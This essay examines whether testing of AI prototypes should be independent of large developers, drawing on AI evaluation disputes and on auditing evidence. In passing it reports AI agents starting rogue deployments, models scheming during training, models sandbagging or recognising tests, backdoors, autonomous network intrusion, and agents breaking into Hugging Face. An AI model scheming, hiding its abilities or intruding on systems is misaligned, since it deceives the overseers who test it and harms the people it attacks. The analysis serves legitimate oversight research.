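# Should Independent Testing of AI Prototypes Be Kept Separate from Large Companies?

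## What makes the testing of an AI prototype independent?

An AI prototype is a model or system that its makers are still developing or have not yet generally released. Evaluators are the people and organisations that test prototypes to find out what they can do and what harm they might cause. The prototypes that draw the most attention come from frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These companies test their own models and also let some outside evaluators test them. The companies choose these outside evaluators and decide what they may see.

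People who want to keep evaluators separate from large companies usually argue that a developer testing its own work is hard to hold accountable, and that outside testers may come up with ideas and methods that nobody inside would try. The question is unsettled in the United States. In September, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that the White House wanted the industry to find ways to police itself, and that organizations were competing to become the industry's accepted third-party evaluator. Some officials and AI executives thought the existing testing groups were too close to the companies. Nearly everyone in this debate wants "independent" testing, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

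### From checkpoint to release

A developer trains a model in stages and saves copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before the company released it, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo is an evaluation organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models.

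Testing at that point comes late, because a developer's own staff may have put the model to work long before release. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in an exercise not tied to a product launch. It examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust.

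Some evaluators want to test models earlier, during training. Apollo Research argued in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) that a model might begin to scheme partway through training, pursuing goals its developers would reject while hiding its intentions, and that the signs might disappear before the final checkpoint, leaving later tests unable to find them. Apollo thinks a scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses well when to misbehave and testers cannot read its reasoning, so testing an earlier checkpoint might catch it before both are true. Assessors could also check the training data to see whether the developer had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, and a log of the developer's decisions to see whether it had fixed the cause or only trained away the symptom. Apollo calls itself very uncertain and had seen no such schemer in the wild when it wrote. It also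 has an interest in the proposal, because it hopes to do the assessments itself.

A model can also need further testing after release. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that a more sophisticated approach than the institute's own would include retesting a model when its developer adds tools such as web search, or when outsiders discover new ways to draw out its abilities.

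Small laboratories also build prototypes, and the people who build them often test them too. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines several such laboratories in Africa. Lelapa AI in South Africa trained its language model InkubaLM on eight high-end processors, using free credits from Microsoft's cloud service, then benchmarked the model itself. Sunbird AI in Uganda ran a speech-recognition study on about 20 hours of processor time, with money from a charitable foundation. If these laboratories depend on a large company, it is the one that supplies their computers.

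### One test from start to finish

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published by the AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026, is a good example. It examines whether a model working alone could find and exploit a way into a company network when the testers had not planted one.

The AI Security Institute tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of machines and services. On an older range, The Last Ones, experts laid out a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which the institute estimated would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A model had completed the attack by April, so the institute built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberate weak spot.

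The institute ran three OpenAI models on the range and switched off their cyber safeguards, which make a model refuse or block hacking requests. With the safeguards on, a model that failed could have been either unable or unwilling to break in. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, got in on every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, so the range was at least hard enough to distinguish between models. GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*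 (2026).

Thesis9 lists three limits that matter as much as the score: no security team was watching the simulated network, a set-up error gave the model a head start, and the public version has its safeguards on. The test therefore supports the claim that this model can break into a fairly secure but unwatched network, not that any subscriber can use it to do so.

Independence also depends on who could repeat the test. The US standards agency NIST ran the Chinese model Kimi K3 through The Last Ones ten times. The model finished once and reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which anyone may download, so another laboratory with a suitable range could check those numbers without asking permission. Nobody can repeat the Zero Energy test unless OpenAI supplies the same models with the safeguards off.

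### Who does the testing

Developers' in-house teams do the core of the testing. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, describes the usual sequence, in which internal staff check whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability and, if it has, whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a recent product of this kind of self-assessment.

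Paid contractors are the next closest to the developer. OpenAI offers payment to all its outside assessors, though some decline it, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). METR is the best-known non-profit tester, and the AI Security Institute is a government body within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Academics also test models, such as the team at two South African universities that built and ran the SAfriSenti benchmark, mostly on the universities' own hardware. Commercial testers include the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for its clients.

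These labels are of limited use because the same organisation can do very different jobs. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three. Outsiders may confirm the developer's own work by re-running its tests or reviewing its reasoning. They may supplement that work by adding expertise, or staff when the company is busy. Or they may test the developer's safety claims with methods they choose themselves, which the Forum calls robustness assessment. A non-profit that only confirms a company's work is doing something useful, but the company has already decided what to test.

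### What independence requires

Adan and colleagues offer the most careful definition of independence. Under it, evaluators need to be free to choose their methods, interpret the results and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers, data and money. They also need to be able to run and repeat tests in practice, and they need an institution stable enough to keep assessing models over time. Adan and colleagues show that a tester can easily meet one of these conditions without meeting another.

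In a 2025 joint exercise among national institutes, researchers from Kenya's AI safety institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which brought local risks into the test. But there is no record that they ran a model. The institutes leading the exercise ran the models and scored the answers with their own instruments. The automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, Kenya's national language, and the people best placed to notice the errors had little control over it. Poverty does not fully explain this division of labour, since Canada has no documented model runs in any of the three published exercises either. The records do not show whether either country chose its role.

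The African research community Masakhane had more say over its Uhura benchmark, which it designed itself. It tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic through their ordinary paid interfaces, partly on free credits from OpenAI. It had no documented right to renew those credits, so it had no secure way to repeat the work on next year's models. The SAfriSenti team controlled its design and most of its hardware and took no outside funding, but it relied on volunteers for annotation, which limited how far the project could grow.

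Adan and colleagues found that, across twelve African projects, control over the design of a test never produced more than partial independence without control over the resources for running it. They concede that this is partly guaranteed because their definition of independence includes the ability to run tests, and that twelve cases cannot settle much statistically. The pattern is still a useful check on companies and governments that count participation as independence.

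Richer testers can also lack the money for some tests. One evaluator was free to choose the method but could not afford to test responsibly whether a model can exploit serious unpublished software flaws. The evaluator told Axios that this would require buying information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

The AI Security Institute has staff, public money and a permanent mandate. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly left it out of pre-release testing for the first time (Kelly, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, 2026). Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that both companies would keep new models from the institute. The December test shows that the institute could still work on OpenAI models with their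 safeguards off. But an evaluator that needs a company's invitation to test its models does not control its own programme, even if its funding is secure.

### Five ties that can bind a tester

The most obvious tie between a tester and a developer is ownership. An in-house team belongs to the company whose product it tests, and the company's managers can reassign or overrule it. The AI Security Institute is part of a government department, which makes it independent of the developers, though presumably not of the government's own aims for the AI industry.

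People ask first about a tester's financial ties to the company. OpenAI states that no payment ever depends on an assessment's results. This removes the direct incentive to report good results, but a contractor still has reason to please the company in order to win another contract. Companies can also support testers by giving them free use of a model. METR told Curi that it takes no funding from frontier labs, but its website acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens, the units companies use to measure model usage.

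A tester who takes no money from a company is still constrained by needing access to its models. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published require assessors to submit their findings for written approval before publication, and they treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. METR got better terms for its risk report. The four companies had no right to approve the public text, but they could redact their own non-public information, and any of them could have left partway through without METR announcing it. METR said it offered that exit because its work depends on good relations with the companies. This dependence also affected how hard it pushed back on redactions.

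Staff move between AI companies and the organisations that test their models, and some have family ties across the two. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR investigated. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. The defence of such moves is that the field is small and people who have worked at a frontier lab know best how to test its models.

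A shared outlook is harder to identify than a financial tie because it can exist without a contract or salary. Critics have pointed to some evaluators' closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophe. People from that movement work in both the labs and the testing groups, and might overlook the same things. Commercial testers have their own habits of thought. Some of today's evaluations grew out of efforts to market new models, and Eric Syphard, who heads AI at Booz Allen, complained to Curi that many of them take a "performance-only view of the world". They leave out, for instance, how often a model writes insecure code.

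Cutting one of these ties leaves the others in place. METR gave up money from the labs but still needs their goodwill. An evaluator with no friends in the industry and no sympathy for its concerns may also not know where to look for problems.

### What a tester gets to see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: contact with the model, information about it, and time. Contact has three levels. With black-box access, a tester can only send queries and read the responses. With grey-box access, the tester can also access some of the model's inner workings, and with white-box access, all of them.

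Queries alone can show that a danger exists, if the tester happens to find it, but they are a poor way to show that a danger is absent. If a model gives a harmful answer once in every thousand tries, a tester who samples a hundred answers has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). Safeguards add to the problem because testers can easily mistake a model's refusal to do something for an inability to do it.

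A version without safeguards removes that confusion and gives a better estimate of what the most malicious users could do with the model. Testing both versions, as OpenAI allowed biology and cybersecurity evaluators to do for GPT-5, also gives some idea of how well the safeguards work. Charnock and colleagues still class access to a version without safeguards as black-box access, along with access to earlier checkpoints and to the model's raw chain of thought, the working text it produces before an answer. A tester who reads that text may notice a model underperforming on purpose.

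Grey-box access lets a tester see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, so the tester can work out how likely a given rare answer is without drawing thousands of samples. The tester may also be able to train the model further on chosen data to see whether a dormant ability emerges. Some grey-box arrangements also show part of the model's internal activity. White-box access shows all of it and lets the tester alter it. Looking inside matters more as models learn to recognise tests, because a deceptive model that detects an evaluation could behave well until release. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need deeper access for this reason. With enough access, however, a dishonest or careless tester could help somebody copy the model, though Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces and on-site work can reduce this risk.

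Reviewers can also use a company's documents to check whether its claims follow from its evidence. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained them to be as dangerous as it could, then asked outsiders to review the method and results over several weeks. Few outsiders had the equipment to run such an experiment. OpenAI changed the final procedure on the reviewers' advice, recorded which suggestions it had accepted, and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. METR did a similar review of one section of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. Such reviewers depend on the company to hand over the relevant documents.

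Some facts are known mainly to a company's staff. Apollo Research points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use and what people do when an alarm goes off. Interviews can reveal where usual practice differs from the written procedure. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with nearly an employee's access, can also test the procedure. METR lists one such exercise, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

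One kind of access does not make up for the lack of another. For example, Charnock and colleagues note that a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, is very hard to find through queries, even with the full training data. They propose three standard access packages, from queries with minimal information to full internal access with comprehensive documents, so that evaluators can at least report which one they had.

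Independent testing takes time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most model evaluations. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with less than three weeks can rarely design a new test or rerun one that failed, so they rely on the tools they already have.

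## Does a tester's dependence on the company change the results?

The developer decides what testers see and for how long, and it benefits from good results, which help it sell its model, raise money and reassure governments. People who want separate testing for the sake of accountability base their argument on this conflict of interest. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier companies largely decide what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. A developer that finds a tester too harsh can hire a more lenient one next time or invite nobody. Testers know this, so those who want to be invited back have a reason to go easy. The public then gets a more favorable picture of the model than the facts support, and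 cannot hold the developer to account for unreported problems.

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues see a conflict of interest not only when companies test their own models but also when an outside tester depends on them for steady work.

Any step of this argument can fail in a particular case. A developer may want to hear bad news early, or may have no gentler tester to hire. A tester may care more about its reputation for rigour than about the next contract. The argument gives good reason to suspect bias, but confirming it requires checking whether results change when the dependence does. That means comparing a tester's results either with the truth, if there is a way to establish it, or with those of a second tester who looks at the same thing under different terms. Such comparisons are rare in AI, so much of the best evidence comes from other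 industries.

### Lying, selecting and honest bias

A tester can report a number it knows is false. A company can collect accurate numbers and publish only the favorable ones. A tester can also sincerely reach the wrong conclusion because it wants the client to be right.

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), written after a series of American financial scandals, proposed a theory of "moral seduction", in which professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested this psychology in experiments. Participants' judgements shifted easily towards a party they were affiliated with, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public statements, which suggests that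 they believed what they were saying.

Working auditors may behave the same way. *Ethical Dilemmas in Auditing* describes a test in which eighty experienced auditors from international accounting firms responded to a made-up case. They were reluctant to issue an opinion that would warn investors because they feared it would push the client into bankruptcy, and the reluctance appeared to be unintentional. A made-up case is weak evidence about real audits, where an auditor also has to think about lawsuits.

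Dishonesty and bias can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Coopers & Lybrand, the auditor of the American drugstore chain Phar-Mor, failed to detect $985 million of overstated earnings over three years, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*. A jury found the firm liable on fraud charges, but an auditor would have signed the same accounts whether they lied or never looked hard enough. The difference matters for remedies, because a penalty for lying does little to change someone who thinks they are telling the truth.

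AI testing leaves a lot of room for unintentional bias. Testers have to decide how hard to push a model before concluding that it cannot do something, and whether an odd result is a finding or a bug in the test. A tester who double-checks only the alarming results will produce a favourable report without falsifying anything.

### Publishing the best of several honest scores

Publishing only selected test results can mislead people even when every tester is honest and unbiased. Suppose a company tests several equally good versions of a model. The test has random error, so their scores scatter around the same true value. If the company publishes only the highest score, that score will tend to overstate how good the model is.

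If the errors follow a normal distribution, the average size of this inflation depends only on the number of versions and the spread of the errors. For two versions it is 1/√π, or about 0.56, standard deviations. For *n* versions it is the average of the largest of *n* random draws, which grows with *n*. The last column below shows the result for a model with a true score of 60 on a test with a standard deviation of 2 points.

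| Versions tested | Average flattery, in standard deviations | Average published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 61.1 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 61.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 62.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 63.1 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 64.0 |

The same thing happens if a company gives one model to five honest testers and publishes the most favorable report, as long as the testers' errors are independent. Hiring more honest testers would not help. Publishing every score would help, and so would retesting the winner from scratch, because its good luck would not carry over.

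Versions of a model usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. A company that tests 27 versions and releases the one that scores highest may well be releasing a better model. But the published score will still tend to be too high, by an amount that depends on how much of the variation between the scores was luck.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the best experiment on this question. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required its dirtier factories to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the state already required auditors to be recertified every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could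 revoke their licence for a false report.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two regions to a new system. They chose an auditor at random for each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool, an arrangement that some people now want to use for AI. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the colleges' readings. The other plants kept the old system, and the colleges also visited a sample of them so that the researchers could compare auditors' reports with the colleges' readings under both systems.

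Under the old system, the auditors' reports were badly wrong. They showed 93 per cent of plants within the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but repeat visits found 59 per cent over it. Auditors reported 73 per cent of plants as just under the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it, when only 19 per cent were in that range. Many auditors had probably not taken all the measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost the auditor about 40,000.

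Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still placed 39 per cent of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the repeat visits.

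Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid it, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. But Duflo and colleagues changed how auditors were assigned, paid, checked and rewarded all at once, and they say the experiment cannot separate the effects. They expected the changes to depend on each other. For instance, a higher fee without checks would leave a plant free to bribe its auditor. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own.

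The most useful lesson for AI is that licences, rotation and the threat of a ban did not keep auditors honest while the plants still chose and paid them. The size of the effect probably does not carry over. A second laboratory can measure the same chimney a week later and get a fairly accurate result, but nobody has an equally good way to measure whether a model would deceive its users. AI evaluators also generally run the tests they report, which Gujarat's auditors often did not. And plants cleaned up because the regulator could punish them, having cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. An accurate report on an AI model might change much less if nobody has similar powers.

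### Credit ratings and drug trials

Credit ratings give clearer evidence of the effect of payment alone. In the issuer-pays model, the company that issues a bond pays an agency to rate it. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) examines the period when two agencies adopted this model at different times. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's went on charging investors until 1974. During those years, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. After it too began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap closed. The rise came in bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in larger fees.

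Duflo and colleagues point to two further studies, both from 2011. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors, and found that the ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, the bundles of loans at the centre of the 2008 crisis. The agency's internal surveillance team judged them more accurately than its ratings team, which was closer to the business side. The difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

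These studies are not randomised, but ratings go up when the issuer starts paying, and go up most where the most money is involved, which is hard to explain without the payment. Unlike the Gujarat case, credit rating also resembles AI testing in that it involves judging something that has not happened yet, so an agency can shade a rating without inventing a measurement. An important difference is that researchers can check the agencies' record, because bonds eventually default or pay out in large numbers, while no comparable record exists for predictions about AI catastrophes.

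The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), the standard summary for drug trials, drew on 75 papers comparing drug and medical device studies by sponsor. Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 27 per cent more often than other studies, and favourable overall conclusions 34 per cent more often. Their conclusions also agreed less well with their results.

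By the usual measures of quality, though, the industry studies were no worse, and they did somewhat better at keeping participants and researchers unaware of who had received which treatment. If the results are biased, the bias probably comes from choices that a quality checklist doesn't cover, such as what to compare a drug with or which results to publish. Companies may also pay for trials mainly when they already expect the drug to work, which could produce more favorable results without any bias. The review compares sponsorship as a whole and cannot separate these causes. It still suggests that an AI evaluation shouldn't be judged only by whether the tester ran it competently, because the developer may already have determined the result by choosing the question.

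### Chatbot Arena

The closest AI case to the best-of-27 example is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. On this public website, people type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses against other models and publishes a ranking, which developers follow closely.

Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that developers could test several unreleased variants at once without publishing the scores of those they dropped. In votes sampled between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard they studied, and they acknowledged this interest in the dispute.

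They also tried the method themselves. They entered two copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena that the copies were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but it does not rebut the complaint, because a developer exploits this noise when it keeps only its best score. The difference between the identical copies shows how much a developer could gain by luck.

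It is harder to tell how much difference this makes. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Testing more variants should produce a larger gain, so the two figures cannot both be right for the same simulation. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread arbitrarily. It estimated the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes came in.

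A rough calculation from the identical copies' scores gives a result closer to Arena's figure. The scores had margins of error of about 20 points either way. If those are the usual 95 per cent margins, the standard deviation was about 10 points, and the luckiest of 27 equally good variants would gain about 20 points by chance. On Arena's scale, a model with a 20-point lead over another should win about 53 per cent of their contests. That is a small advantage, but it can still move a model up several places when scores are close together.

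New votes remove the effect of luck, but they cannot help if the company tests one model and releases another, because votes on the first do not measure how good the second is. Meta's leaderboard entry was called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a version customised to appeal to human voters. Arena then added the publicly available version to the leaderboard and released more than 2,000 of the contested match-ups.

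Arena disputes that private testing is a problem in itself. In a statement on X quoted by The Decoder, its operators wrote that if such testing "helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing." That is a reasonable argument if the goal is to satisfy voters' preferences. Singh and colleagues worried that developers would make models that pleased Arena's voters but improved little at anything else. In one experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena answered that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about the live leaderboard.

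Singh and colleagues also accused Arena of an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. Arena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity, and that large laboratories submitted more because they built more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Arena did not dispute the count of 27 for Meta in its reply.

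The dispute led to some changes. Arena, then called LMArena, stated openly in its policy of 27 May that developers may test multiple variants before release (LMArena, 2025). It promised to publish a list of retired models and all the votes behind the leaderboard. If a developer has tested more than 10 variants in parallel, Arena now labels the score "provisional" until the released model has collected 2,000 fresh votes. Arena did not adopt two further measures that Singh and colleagues had asked for, a ban on withdrawing scores and a strict limit on private variants, perhaps three at a time. A developer that tests exactly 10 variants gets no label, although the best score among 10 equally good variants is, on average, about one and a half standard deviations too high by chance.

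Nobody in this dispute showed that Arena changed a score to please a developer. The problem was what developers could leave out. But Arena's finances have since changed. It began as a university project, became a company in April 2025, and had raised $250 million from investors by June 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). It also sells an evaluation service to AI developers (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so it now earns money from the kind of company it ranks, as credit rating agencies do.

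### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Many people assumed that Epoch kept the problems secret from AI companies. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25 per cent of them. Earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent.

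OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of it. Epoch first disclosed OpenAI's involvement in an acknowledgement added to its paper on the day o3 was announced. In a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a contractor complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised, Fortune (2025) reported. He said that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He added that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the material.

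*Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out Epoch AI's terms with OpenAI, which had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except that Epoch was finalising a set of 50 for which OpenAI would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results without OpenAI's permission, but it needed written permission to show the questions to anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly. Epoch conceded that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and that it had not done so systematically.

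So Epoch had freedom over its own results, but OpenAI had a benchmark that its competitors could not see. Even without training on the problems, a developer can use a test like this to compare many experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score. Several commenters on the LessWrong post thought this was a bigger concern than cheating. There is no evidence that OpenAI did either with o3.

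When Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent OpenAI had claimed, according to Gülen (2025) in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*. The gap has innocent explanations. BusinessGhana reported that Epoch's newer version of the benchmark had 290 problems, against 180 in the earlier one. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public model was a different one and that every released version used less computing power. An OpenAI employee said that the company had adapted the released model for speed and everyday use. Both figures may be correct, but customers could not buy the model that scored 25 per cent, and only OpenAI had tested it on the problems.

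In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer was scathing about the held-back problems. He pointed out that if OpenAI had the questions, it could pay mathematicians to solve them, which was a good objection. He also predicted that OpenAI would never allow an independent assessment of o3, but this was too pessimistic, as Epoch later tested the released version.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* allows a partial check using a later model. By then the benchmark had a main set, called Tiers 1–3, and a smaller, harder set called Tier 4. OpenAI had all 290 questions in the main set and the solutions to 237. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of the rest, as one would expect if access helped. In Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems, with solutions, and had not seen the other 20. The model solved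 55 per cent of the problems OpenAI had not seen and 25 per cent of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. The Tier 4 result answers Romer's objection better than the main-set result does, because OpenAI could not have hired mathematicians to solve questions it did not have. But 20 problems are too few to rule out a modest advantage, and the result covers only one model.

Epoch now states on its benchmark page that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a different arrangement for a newer set of unsolved problems. Epoch alone owns the set, and anyone, including OpenAI's rivals, can buy the programs that check whether an answer is right. As of July 2026, only OpenAI had bought them.

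The benchmark's ownership was a weakness, but errors in its problems could easily have distorted scores more than OpenAI's access did. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, fixing 135 and removing 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A tester with no ties to any company could have made the same mistakes.

### Would a company want to fool itself?

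Defenders of in-house testing argue first that companies know their models better than outsiders do. Thurnherr and colleagues accept that much of the expertise and data needed to design good tests is in the private sector, and they list high expertise and low cost as advantages of having AI companies develop their own tests. A company's staff have watched the model through training, can try hundreds of approaches, and do not have to negotiate for access. An outsider who has a week and can only query the model will miss things that staff would find.

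A company also suffers if it hides a fault from itself. OpenAI gained nothing when its agents broke into Hugging Face. A developer that believes an inflated score may release the wrong model or spend a year on the wrong research. Besiroglu argued similarly about FrontierMath, saying that AI laboratories benefit greatly from test sets that have not leaked into training. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought OpenAI's 25 per cent score was legitimate and that the company had no incentive to lie about its internal results. He added that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had run its own test.

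Romer replied that Glazer was thinking like an academic, whose career would end if colleagues caught him lying. In a winner-take-all market, Romer argued, a company may need to mislead people only until it has an unbeatable lead, because customers will have nowhere else to go by the time the truth comes out. This explains how a company could profit from a lie, but it is not evidence that OpenAI told one. The theory also fits AI poorly so far, because several developers compete closely and customers who feel deceived can switch.

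Still, Glazer's argument applies better to a company's internal results than to the ones it publishes. Meta had good reason to want accurate scores for all 27 of its variants, but no reason to publish the bad ones. The argument also depends on who is harmed. A fault that makes a model crash hurts the developer because customers complain, but if a fault helps a stranger attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on the hospital. Similarly, factory owners in Gujarat presumably had a fair idea of how much their plants polluted, but the pollution mostly harmed other people.

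Defenders of in-house testing have more evidence on their side about who should do the work. Griffin and Tang's surveillance team was on the same payroll as the ratings team and still judged more accurately. In Gujarat, the same audit firms became more truthful when someone else assigned and paid them. In both cases, people's working terms seem to have mattered more than which organisation employed them. A developer could therefore leave much of the search for faults to its own experts, who are best placed to find them, if somebody else decided which results the public sees. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publication already threaten the independence of embedded evaluators, so the same condition applies to them.

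## Does independence make research and testing more inventive?

The other main argument for separation is that people outside the large companies will come up with research and tests that nobody inside would, since even an honest tester can run the wrong test. A small independent group has no product to launch, so it can spend a year on a question that won't help sales, try a method that a company would think too unlikely to work, and say in public that a developer is wrong. Even the large developers' own body, the Frontier Model Forum, says that outside assessments may add "robust methodological independence".

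A group can disagree with the companies more freely when it needs them less. In a comment on the LessWrong post *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with developers "would be a bummer but by no means an existential threat". Redwood can presumably be blunter than METR, which needs the companies' goodwill.

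Direct evidence on whether independent AI evaluators are more inventive is thin, so the argument leans on research about innovation elsewhere.

### Replacing a profitable product

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a newcomer, because some of the profit from a new product only replaces profit the monopolist already had. Economists call this the replacement effect. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year from a product, and a better one would earn $130 million but wipe out sales of the old one. The company would gain only $30 million a year by introducing it, while a newcomer who took over the whole market would gain $130 million. If the new product costs the equivalent of $50 million a year to develop, only the newcomer would profit from it.

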